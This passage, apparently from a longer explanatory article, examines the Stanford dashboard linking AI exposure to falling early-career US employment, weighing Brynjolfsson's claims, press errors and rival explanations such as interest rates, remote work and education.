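Pay may have stayed stable because AI raises it in some jobs and lowers it in others. If AI takes over a bookkeeper's data entry, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, which tends to raise pay even if there are fewer jobs. If AI takes over the difficult judgments instead, more people can do the remaining work, which tends to lower pay. Across many occupations, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

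The other explanation is sticky wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now cite research suggesting that starting pay, like the pay of existing staff, is slow to fall. Hiring is easier to change than pay. About a quarter of early-career workers turn 26 and leave the group each year, and others resign, so a firm can reduce their number quickly by leaving vacancies unfilled.

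## How did Brynjolfsson interpret the numbers in June 2026?

In June 2026, Brynjolfsson said that the decline in young workers' employment was persistent and remained when he excluded the technology industry. He left the cause open in his most quoted remark. He also predicted that AI would change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and that much of the productivity gain was still to come. Some press accounts were more definite than he was about AI's role, and several got figures or quotations wrong.

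### "Whatever it is, it's not going away"

In a June 27 Fortune interview with Lichtenberg, Brynjolfsson discussed the dashboard at length and said of the effect, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The readings support his point about persistence, since employment of exposed early-career workers had been falling year over year since October 2023. They can't show what the effect is, and he didn't claim in that remark that they do.

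Lichtenberg was less cautious. Several of the article's strongest claims are the journalist's own, or paraphrases without a quotation:

| Subject | Brynjolfsson's quoted words | Lichtenberg's words |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Whatever it is" | AI is "eliminating the on-ramp" |
| Technology sector | Without it, "you still get this effect" | The pattern "held every time" |
| Remote work | None | He "isolated remote-work effects" |
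| Interest rates | None | The hypothesis "points the wrong direction" |

The "on-ramp" is the entry-level work through which people start a career. The image fits the evidence of reduced hiring, but that evidence doesn't establish that AI is responsible. The image fits less well with another figure in the article, a 1.7% year-over-year decline among workers aged 31 to 34, apparently in the most exposed occupations. Those workers were about 27 to 31 when ChatGPT came out, so most of them were already past entry-level work.

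Construction and other work sensitive to interest rates has little exposure to AI. If high rates were the main problem, employment should have fallen most in the less exposed occupations, and the gap would have narrowed. This argument is weaker for technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs and can also suffer when borrowing is expensive, but the pattern remains when those companies are excluded.

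Lichtenberg wrote that Brynjolfsson had "now stress-tested the finding against every major counter-argument". Most of these tests were not new, because the 2025 paper already left out technology firms and looked separately at jobs that people can't do from home. "Every" is also too strong, since the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's own June research note cites a 2026 study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which remote work can explain the decline in junior hiring.

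Another objection concerns the exposure scores. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers, writers and other jobs commonly considered at risk. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the comparison in July in *‘We are driving in the fog’*. Slok also found that measures of what AI could do give higher scores than measures of actual use. Because the dashboard only ranks occupations, the differences for particular jobs matter more to it than the difference in overall level.

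### A less guarded interview

Brynjolfsson was less careful in McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, an undated podcast apparently from about the same time. He recalled a graduating Stanford student without a job who had asked, "Is my generation doomed?" He tried to give her some hope, but told the hosts that "there are a lot of jobs being destroyed". The payroll data support a narrower claim, that firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs while total employment at the sampled firms has grown.

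He also said that the first study found "about a 13 percent drop in employment" among young workers in the most exposed occupations, and that the drop was "16 or 17 percent now". But the published 13% and 16% figures were relative declines, not drops in employment, and 17% does not appear in any published version. The transcript also gives the age group as 22 to 26 instead of 22 to 25. McKinsey edited the transcript for length and clarity, so some of these errors may not be Brynjolfsson's.

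Earlier in the conversation, he had said that companies judging their own AI projects "don't want only correlations", because a manager needs to know what caused a change. The dashboard measures a correlation, so it doesn't meet that standard.

### The figures in the Fortune article

Three of the article's statements about the data don't match the lab's documents.

| Lichtenberg | Stanford's documents |
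|---|---|
| The original paper covered data "through August 2025" | The first version ended in July 2025 and the second in September |
| The dashboard has "nearly four years" of data since ChatGPT | November 2022 to April 2026 is 41 months, or about three years and five months |
| The effect has grown by "roughly half a percentage point per month" | The kept-pace shortfall rose from 15% to 19% in eleven months, or by about 0.36 points a month |

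The first error probably comes from confusing the paper's publication date, August 26, with the end of its data.

The third is harder to judge, because Lichtenberg didn't say which measure the half point refers to, and the authors published the 15% and 19% figures only in August. Half a point a month would have taken the shortfall from 15% to about 20.5%. Even allowing for rounding, the shortfall grew by at most about 0.45 points a month.

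The half point fits the average since ChatGPT's release. By April 2026, the index for early-career workers stood at about 87.6 in the most exposed occupations and 107.0 in the least exposed, a gap of 19.4 points after 41 months, or 0.47 points a month. Lichtenberg may have used this average. But an average can't show that the effect grew "consistently, month after month", and the article also mentions Brynjolfsson's caution that the monthly changes are noisy.

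Another set of figures in the article adds something useful. For early-career workers in highly exposed occupations, Lichtenberg reported a 2.8% decrease to April 2024 and a decline of more than 4% a year since then. These figures fit the dashboard if the 2.8% is an annual rate:

1. Seventeen months at −2.8% a year take the index from 100 to about 96.
2. To get from 96 to 87.6 over the next 24 months, employment has to fall by about 4.5% a year.

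So the decline did speed up after the first year and a half. This agrees with the authors' February finding that the effect becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The decline did not speed up further in the June and July 2026 readings.

### Bigger than the Industrial Revolution

Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg that the Industrial Revolution "automated, augmented our muscles, and now we're doing it for our minds." He expects the change to be "bigger and 10 times faster". He didn't give a date, but if the Industrial Revolution lasted about 80 years (conventionally 1760 to 1840), a change ten times faster would take about eight.

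This is a forecast about the whole economy, and the dashboard can't confirm it. Early-career workers in exposed jobs are only about 4% of the sample, and their employment could fall for years without an industrial revolution.

He does not expect human work to end soon, which is compatible with work changing rapidly. In *AI, jobs, and productivity*, an undated Faster, Please! podcast from around the same summer, he expected "several decades worth of humans and machines working together" and called the timelines of most of his Silicon Valley friends "way too short".

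### Why he expects productivity gains to come late

Brynjolfsson's forecast relies on what he calls the productivity J-curve. A company that buys a powerful new technology also has to redesign its work, train its staff and sometimes develop new products. Those investments take time and money right away but produce little measurable output until later. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, forming a curve shaped like a J.

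An invented insurance company shows how. It employs 100 people, and each person who works on claims initially handles ten a day.

| Stage | Handling claims | Redesigning the work | Claims a day | Claims per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| During the change | 80 | 20 | 800 | 8 |
| Afterward | 100 | 0 | 1,400 | 14 |

During the change, the company seems 20% less productive, although its employees are working as hard as before, because twenty of them are building something valuable that doesn't count as output. When the new process is ready, productivity is 40% higher than at the start.

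Brynjolfsson told Faster, Please! that AI's returns had so far been "somewhat disappointing", but that this was natural because steam and electricity took decades to pay off. But he said of AI, "I don't think it's going to be decades this time", in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. He told McKinsey that national statistics showed early signs of gains, and in the Barron's clip *Erik Brynjolfsson* he estimated US productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7%, double the average of the previous decade.

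The J-curve is plausible, but weak early results are poor evidence for it, because we would also expect them if AI's benefits were small. We could tell the two apart only if results later improved because of AI.

### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson has a ten-year bet on productivity with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who doubts that new technology will bring back fast growth. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, according to the terms quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by one of his co-authors.

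"I'm already ahead," he told Lichtenberg, adding that he had always expected the gains to be "backloaded". An early lead helps because the bet is on average productivity growth. If productivity had grown by 2.1% a year until mid-2026, for example, he would need only about 1.3% a year for the rest of the decade to win.

Winning the bet wouldn't prove Brynjolfsson right about AI, because the terms don't mention AI and the measurement starts just as the pandemic began to disrupt work. The bet doesn't depend on employment either, since productivity could grow by 3% a year whether or not young accountants were finding jobs.

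### The disagreement with Daron Acemoglu

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel economics prize in 2024, expects far smaller gains. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over the next decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. He expects that automating only about 5% of tasks will be profitable for companies in the near term, which would add 1% to 1.5% to GDP.

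Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025 is growth of 2.7%. If that is double the earlier average, growth was about 1.35 points above the old trend in that one year, which is roughly as much as Acemoglu expects AI to add to GDP in total. Both could still be right about the numbers if most of the extra growth in 2025 had causes other than AI.

"I don't get how he has such low productivity numbers," Brynjolfsson said of Acemoglu in the June 27 interview. Lichtenberg wrote that Brynjolfsson also finds it somewhat contradictory for Acemoglu to say that AI could deliver significant gains if people used it correctly. But Acemoglu can believe without contradiction that AI has great potential and that companies are mostly using it wrongly. He wants AI that lets workers do new things, and thinks that very large gains from automation alone would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning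 AI as broadly capable as people.

Both economists want AI to complement workers instead of replacing them, and Brynjolfsson said they had both been "trying to beat that drum". On July 13, Acemoglu signed a statement that Brynjolfsson had organized with three others. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes the statement, which warns that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. Both could sign because the statement says "could", whereas Brynjolfsson had said in June that he thought AI would bring such a transformation.

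Their disagreement is more about productivity than jobs. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Brynjolfsson's co-author Chandar describes a Wall Street Journal panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Five of them, including Chandar and Acemoglu, predicted a net loss of jobs, while eight expected no change and two expected job growth. A person can therefore expect modest productivity gains and still worry about employment.

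Press accounts have blurred Acemoglu's views too:

- **"Brainless":** On June 27, Lichtenberg wrote that Acemoglu had called much of the AI productivity discourse "brainless". In the original interview, the word first described talk about capitalism. Acemoglu then applied it to about 80% of the AI discourse, without singling out productivity.
- **"10 percent job displacement":** Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, reported that Acemoglu considered this likely within a decade. The quoted words are that AI "can" do 10% of tasks or jobs by then. A job that AI can do isn't necessarily one that a person loses.
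- **"We are driving in the fog":** In July, Lichtenberg attributed this line about the joint statement to the economist Anton Korinek. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes it to Tom Cunningham, another of the organizers.

### Richardson's reading

In the June post introducing the dashboard, Richardson makes three main points about jobs: AI's effect is "modest" in the aggregate, "dramatic differences emerge" by career stage, and employment is growing "where AI amplifies human abilities and potential". The first two fairly describe the employment figures, apart from the assumption that AI explains them.

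The third claim fails for early-career workers, the group the dashboard is best known for. Among them, the lab found no clear relationship between employment and the share of AI use that is complementary. Richardson has a better case for experienced workers, whose employment has tended to grow in occupations with more complementary use, but the post doesn't limit the claim to them.

Employment growth alone is also weak evidence that AI amplifies anyone's abilities, because employment across all ages has grown in every exposure group since November 2022. It would be circular to call older software developers "amplified" because their employment is rising, and then cite that rise as evidence that amplification creates jobs.

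Lichtenberg took the distinction further, writing that early-career workers are "concentrated in the most automatable layer of any occupation". The dashboard can't show whether this is true, because it assigns one automation share to a whole occupation. A 23-year-old accountant who checks receipts has the same score as a 50-year-old who advises clients.

### The more guarded statement in August

Brynjolfsson and colleagues were more careful in the statement released with their August 12 revision. "These are descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI," they wrote. They said they could not yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause, though they saw several reasons to think it might play a meaningful role.

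In June, Lichtenberg described a finding that had survived every major objection. In August, the authors wrote that several prominent alternatives "do not appear sufficient" to explain the pattern, so those alternatives may still explain part of it. They also listed evidence against their case. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

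Some of the added caution reflects new results, since the within-firm estimates had become less stable after the authors improved their data. The format also matters, because three researchers summarizing a paper can include qualifications that a news interview tends to leave out.

Brynjolfsson stood by the main finding. In a Washington Post interview a week later, he called the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He also said the labor market is "closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers". But he saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction" and predicted an unremarkable unemployment rate in 2030. In June, his lab had already described the overall differences in employment as modest, so his view may not have changed in the way the "Now" in Slashdot's headline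 suggests.

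## Is AI the cause?

The dashboard measures a correlation, so it can't show whether AI is the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes early-career employment trends as "noticeably correlated with AI exposure".

AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody has shown how large a part. Interest rates and the end of the technology hiring boom can account for some of the decline in 2022 and 2023, but little of the decline since. Education and remote work are harder to rule out as causes. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Brynjolfsson says AI "is not the whole story, but it's part of the story".

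### The regression with controls

Occupations with high AI exposure also tend to need a degree and to suit remote work. Either could explain why young people's employment in them has fallen. In their August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations, along with interest rates, in a regression across about 600 occupations, which they ran separately for each age group:

$$\Delta_o = a + \sum_{q=2}^{5} b_q\,1\{o \in q\} + c\,X_o + \epsilon_o$$

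- $\Delta_o$, $a$ and $\epsilon_o$ mean the same as in the regression on Claude use: the percentage change in employment in occupation $o$ from November 2022 to June 2026, a constant and the unexplained variation.
- $1\{o \in q\}$ equals 1 if the occupation belongs to exposure quintile $q$ and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out quintile 1, the point of comparison.
- $b_q$ measures how far employment growth in quintile $q$ lies above or below growth in quintile 1. The result of interest is $b_5$, for the most exposed quintile.
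- $X_o$ stands for the controls, such as the share of workers with a college degree, and $c$ for their effects.

An invented economy with 20 occupations shows what a control does.

| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Few graduates | +8% (9 occupations) | 0% (1 occupation) |
| Many graduates | −4% (1 occupation) | −12% (9 occupations) |

On average, employment grows by 6.8% in the low-exposure occupations and falls by 10.8% in the high-exposure ones, a gap of 17.6 points. Among occupations with the same level of education, the gap is only 8 points. The rest arises because most high-exposure occupations employ graduates, and graduate occupations do worse.

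The table gives the real results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018. The first coefficient, −0.179, is the unadjusted gap of 17.9 percentage points given earlier.

| Controls | Coefficient | Standard error | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | 0.036 | Yes |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −0.178 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Remote work | −0.152 | 0.046 | Yes |
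| College share | −0.091 | 0.053 | No, only at 10% |
| All three | −0.080 | 0.057 | No |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, while controlling for remote work shrinks it by about 15% and controlling for education by about half. With all three controls, the remaining gap could be due to chance. In the larger sample of firms with records since 2021, the gap shrinks even more, from −0.193 to −0.051.

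The gap of −0.080 is not statistically significant, but it could still be real. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.03, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as the original.

The result also depends on the benchmark. The least exposed quintile has no occupation where more than 35% of workers went to college, so it offers few good comparisons for graduate jobs. The middle quintile offers more. The gap between its coefficients and those of the most exposed quintile is 16.6 points without controls and 13.6 points with all three. In the larger sample, the gap falls from 19.3 to 13.8 points. The published tables give no margin of error for this comparison, but the comparison suggests that the controls weaken the finding less than the drop to −0.080 implies.

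### Interest rates

The best-known rival explanation comes from two economists at Google, which sells AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the Federal Reserve caused most of the decline by raising interest rates, which rose more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile work in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider the sectors most sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. Less than 2% of workers in the least exposed quintile work in those sectors.

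Skeptics' best evidence is the timing. In a database of 238 million US job postings, vacancies in the quintile most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT launched. By June 2023, young software engineers and customer service workers had already seen almost half of their employment decline. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, which offered the data protection that large companies want, until that August, so firms are very unlikely to have replaced junior staff nationwide with it by then.

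Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a hiring slowdown would reduce employment most among young workers even without AI. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, which hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, while every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it.

This example weakens one of the Stanford argument's main supports, because a hiring freeze at first shrinks only the youngest group, whatever the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat older workers as a kind of control group. They reason that if something other than AI were hurting exposed occupations, it should hurt experienced workers in them too.

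Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using estimates by Gregor Zens and two co-authors of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. Occupations with high AI exposure are less sensitive on average, with a correlation of about −0.33. Adding these estimates to the regression changes the coefficient only from −0.179 to −0.178.

That test is weaker than it looks. The sensitivity estimates come from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture effects on goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies and banks. They also don't distinguish workers by age, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged in February. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research to support their own argument, because it found that rate changes affected workers with easily automated tasks more.

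Interest rates explain the beginning of the decline better than its continuation. Rates stopped rising in mid-2023, stayed level and then fell, while the gap kept widening. The effects of the earlier increases would have to last a very long time to reduce young people's hiring in 2026. The Stanford researchers partly agree. In their February note, they attribute some of the early decline to causes other than AI.

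Sweden offers a similar test because its central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. An analysis in ProMarket uses that gap to separate the effects of interest rates and ChatGPT on job advertisements, and finds little evidence of a ChatGPT effect. But advertisements don't show the age of the people hired, so an effect limited to young workers might not appear in them.

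### Overhiring by technology companies

Young programmers would have had trouble finding work in 2022 and 2023 even without ChatGPT. Technology companies slowed their hiring in those years after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A tax change added to the pressure, because from 2022 US companies could no longer immediately deduct research costs, including the cost of developing software.

Technology firms account for about a seventh of the gap, and most of it remains when they are excluded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran the regression on firms with records since 2021. The coefficient is −0.193 for the full sample of these firms, −0.190 without computer occupations, and −0.166 without technology firms.

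The test doesn't cover overhiring elsewhere. A bank that took on too many junior analysts in 2021 stays in the sample, and its later cutbacks look the same as cutbacks due to AI.

### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have mistaken an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. The two are easy to confuse because they affect mostly the same jobs. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between AI exposure and remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

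In their account, a firm hires a junior partly as an investment. The junior needs supervision now but may become a valuable senior later. Remote work makes supervision more costly and learning slower, so the investment pays less. In slightly simplified notation, their model puts the value of a junior at:

$$V_J = \frac{p - w + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}$$

- $V_J$ and $V_S$ are what one more junior and one more senior are worth to the firm.
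- $p$ is what the junior produces in a year, minus the value of the senior time that supervision takes up, and $w$ is the junior's wage.
- $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, and $\delta$ the rate at which they leave.
- $r$ is the discount rate, which makes future gains count for less than present ones.

In a made-up example, a junior produces \$5,000 a year more than their wage, a senior is worth \$100,000, $\lambda$ is 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.20 and $r$ is 0.05. The junior is then worth (5,000 + 25,000) / 0.50, or \$60,000. If remote work adds \$3,000 a year to the cost of supervision and lowers $\lambda$ to 0.20, the junior's value falls to (2,000 + 20,000) / 0.45, or about \$49,000. This gives the firm a reason to hire fewer juniors that does not involve AI.

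Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work separately, then together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to ADP data and got the opposite result. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure.

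| Data | Measure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, 2023 to 2025 | AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Lambert and Schindler, 2023 to 2025 | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| ADP, 2025 compared with 2019 | AI exposure | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| ADP, 2025 compared with 2019 | Remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

Controlling for remote work removes most of the AI effect in Lambert and Schindler's data, but in ADP's data it makes the AI effect larger, and the remote-work effect changes sign.

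In an appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference to the samples, because the specifications are identical. But the studies also define junior workers differently, as a footnote in the same paper mentions. Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the position, which their data provider infers from job titles and work histories, mostly on LinkedIn, while the ADP version uses age. A 40-year-old in an entry-level job would therefore count as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

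The ADP result also depends on the base year. In the joint estimate, the 2018 coefficient for AI exposure is −0.59 and statistically significant, which means exposed occupations hired an unusually large share of young people in 2019. The decline by 2025 would be 0.93 points if measured from 2018, instead of 1.52 points from 2019.

Lambert and Schindler also ran a test that doesn't rely on differences in exposure scores. They matched firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, then compared those that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that had not. In the following years, the junior share of hires and the share of postings open to people with little experience fell by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised such jobs. They had no equivalent measure of actual AI use, so they could not test the AI explanation as directly.

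Natalia Emanuel and two colleagues estimate that remote work can account for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young college graduates since 2019. That rise began before generative AI spread.

Remote work explains less of the pattern in the ADP employment figures. Accounting for it shrinks the main coefficient from −0.179 to −0.152, and the pattern still appears in jobs that people can't do from home, as it did in the 2025 study. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

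The two causes may also work together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate, routine tasks that machines could read. A manager who already sends a junior written instructions and gets back a file can send the same instructions to a chatbot. If so, removing the effect of remote work from the estimate would also remove part of the effect of AI.

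### Education

Controlling for education weakens the Stanford finding more than any other control does. The researchers don't dispute the number, but there is disagreement about what it means.

The decline may reflect a problem with graduate jobs in general, not AI. For example, school and college closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, and employers would notice this most in jobs that depend on formal education. Those jobs also have high AI exposure, so the decline would look like an effect of AI. If this explanation is correct, it is right to control for college share, and the better estimate is about −0.09.

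The other possibility is that AI acts through education. If AI replaces codified knowledge, as the authors suspect, it will reduce demand for graduates because of what their education taught them. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect it is supposed to isolate, like testing whether smoking is harmful by comparing only people with equally damaged lungs. In that case, the estimate without the education control, −0.18, is better.

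Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the two estimates bracket a range. That is reasonable if education is the only remaining problem, but even −0.09 may not be an effect of AI, because it could still include the effects of remote work or anything else that differs between occupations.

In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, early-career employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed. A problem with college graduates can't easily explain that. But the pattern is weaker in occupations where most workers have a degree, as was already visible in the 2025 study, and that fits a general problem with graduate jobs better.

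The fact that the gap has kept widening doesn't settle whether AI is the cause either. Workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 15 to 19 when schools closed in March 2020, while those aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were 19 to 23 at the time of the closures. If lost schooling hurts job prospects, the effect could well have grown as the younger group entered the job market.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

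The Stanford data contain a pre-trend, a difference between groups that was already developing before the supposed cause arrived. This is a warning that something else may be responsible. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. Office staff could keep working during lockdowns, while many restaurants and hotels closed. Since then, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed.

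Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide that fall into two parts. About 13 points reversed the pandemic boom and returned the exposed occupations to their earlier relative level by November 2022. The other 17 points took them below that level. If the fall were only a return to normal, it should have stopped at the earlier level, but it continued for more than three years.

This is a good argument against a simple pandemic rebound, but the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. The first 13 points, before its release, took about 29 months (5.4 points a year), and the next 17 or 18 took 43 months (about 5 points a year). One cause may have replaced another, as the researchers' account requires, or a single longer-lasting cause may have driven the whole decline.

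The baseline is also short. Records from 2018 and 2019 can't show whether the relative level in those years was normal.

### A job market with little hiring

Economists call the fall in both hiring and separations since 2022 a "low hire, low fire" market. First jobs are hard to find in such a market, even though people who already have jobs can keep them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the St. Louis Fed, who think the business cycle still explains young workers' difficulties.

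This explains why younger workers do worse than older ones. It can also explain part of the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs, because people start them at different ages. For example, an accounting firm and a nursing home might each employ 100 people aged 22 to 25 and lose 55 of them a year as workers resign or turn 26. The accounting firm recruits from college, so it has to hire all 55 replacements. The nursing home hired many of its staff at 18 or 19, so 20 of them turn 22 each year and it needs only 35 new hires. If both cut hiring of this age group by a fifth, after a year the accounting firm has 11 fewer workers aged 22 to 25 and the nursing home has 7 fewer.

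Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that a similar divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and less exposed jobs are more alike in how much they depend on new hiring. This is evidence that the explanation doesn't account for the whole gap. However, the younger group is small and its numbers are volatile, and nobody has calculated how much of the gap comes from the difference in starting ages.

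### How strong are the authors' four counterarguments?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer four findings in reply to doubts about AI's role.

| Finding | How strong it is |
|---|---|
| The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked | Strong against interest rates, weak against remote work and education, whose effects could also last |
| Exposed occupations had returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 | Fairly strong against a pandemic rebound, but the relative decline did not accelerate afterward |
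| The decline is greatest where people use AI for automation, and it fades with age | The best evidence for AI in particular, though not conclusive |
| US government data show similar raw patterns by age and industry | Useful as confirmation of the decline, weak as evidence of its cause |

The automation finding matters most because interest rates, education and remote work don't obviously explain it. If high rates were to blame, for example, young workers' employment shouldn't depend on whether people ask Claude to do a task or to help with it.

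But the jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI are probably also easier to offshore, because work that someone can describe in a short message and check when it comes back is easy to send to a contractor abroad. Offshoring could therefore produce the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a decline even in jobs that people can't do remotely, which they take as evidence that outsourcing isn't the only explanation.

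The results are similar with five other measures of AI exposure. Early-career employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 10% to 13% on each of them, so the finding doesn't depend on one set of scores. But the agreement is weak evidence about the cause, because a measure that also ranks office jobs near the top will reflect whatever else has happened to those jobs.

### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

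A more direct test would be whether young people's employment falls at firms that use AI. The Stanford researchers can't run it because firms are anonymous in ADP's data. Instead they grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of early-career workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the most use, and it fell least in the states with the least use. This fits an AI effect, but states with heavy Claude use may also have more technology firms and more remote work.

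*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms, using LinkedIn résumés and job postings from more than 280,000 of them in the US. A firm counted as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of employment.

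In the May 2026 version, Hosseini and Lichtinger report three comparisons:

- **Adopters and other firms:** junior employment followed parallel paths from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters, by about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015.
- **More and less exposed jobs:** at adopters, junior employment fell by roughly 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones between late 2022 and early 2025.
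- **Before and after adoption:** junior employment began to fall about two quarters after a firm's first integrator posting and was down 8% after eight quarters. There was no significant difference in the two years before the posting.

As in the ADP data, slower hiring accounts for most of the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that junior employment at firms that adopted AI reacts more strongly to interest rates.

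The early start is hard to explain because few firms could have automated much junior work by early 2023. The first comparison also counts a firm as an adopter from then even if it posted its first integrator job in late 2024. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back on hiring because they expected AI to take over junior tasks soon, though they say their data can't test this directly. If they are right, AI reduced hiring before it replaced any work, and hiring could recover if firms expected too much of AI.

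Danish evidence suggests that AI is not the cause. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to government employment records. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, the 2025 version of the study found no effect on earnings or hours, with little uncertainty. It also found no change in job creation or losses at workplaces that adopted AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the 2026 version finds the same age pattern in Denmark as in the United States, but no relation between that pattern and whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI.

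If AI use inside firms were driving the decline, we would expect a larger decline at firms that encourage AI use. The Danish study didn't find one, which is serious evidence against that explanation. This doesn't contradict the American study outright, because that study looked at firms that hire someone to rebuild their work around AI, a much bigger change than a manager telling staff to try a chatbot.

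Neither kind of comparison is an experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four problems with treating adoption as a cause:

- **Firms choose to adopt.** A company that already plans to run with fewer juniors may hire an AI integrator to make that possible. The plan would then cause both the adoption and the decline.
- **Adoption is hard to measure.** At a law firm with no AI policy, half the associates may use a chatbot every day. Counting that firm as a non-adopter makes the difference between the groups look too small.
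- **Firms can act in anticipation.** If a company freezes junior hiring a year before it installs any AI, the effect comes before its apparent cause.
- **Firms affect one another.** When an adopter turns away ten graduates, a competitor without AI may hire them. The two firms then differ by 20 juniors, although total employment hasn't changed. The reverse can happen too: if the adopter wins customers with lower prices, the competitor may also cut jobs, and the comparison will miss that loss.

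## Do other data show the same pattern?

Other US data partly show the same pattern. Government records show falling employment and hiring of young workers in the industries most exposed to AI. But in a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in ADP's records. The dashboard is therefore better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size nationwide.

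### How ADP's firms differ from other employers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP sample with Census Bureau data on private-sector firms. The firms in the sample are larger, and very few have under ten employees. The sample also overrepresents manufacturing and wholesale trade, and underrepresents retail, hotel and restaurant work.

AI-exposed occupations are more common in the sample than in national surveys, among both men and women. This affects totals but doesn't distort the growth rate of any exposure group. In the sample, the two most exposed quintiles held about 57% of early-career jobs, so an 11% decline there lowered total early-career employment by about 6%. If the national share were 45%, for example, the same decline would lower the national total by about 5%.

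The size of the decline also varies by region. Early-career employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. An earlier study found that Northeastern workplaces were somewhat overrepresented among ADP's clients, but this should have little effect on the overall figure of 12%, because the decline in the Northeast is close to it.

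A bigger problem is that the sample includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are particularly concerned that jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample, in which case the sample would show losses even if the country had lost no jobs. Applications to start new businesses have been well above pre-pandemic levels, so some jobs may have moved this way.

### The comparison with national surveys

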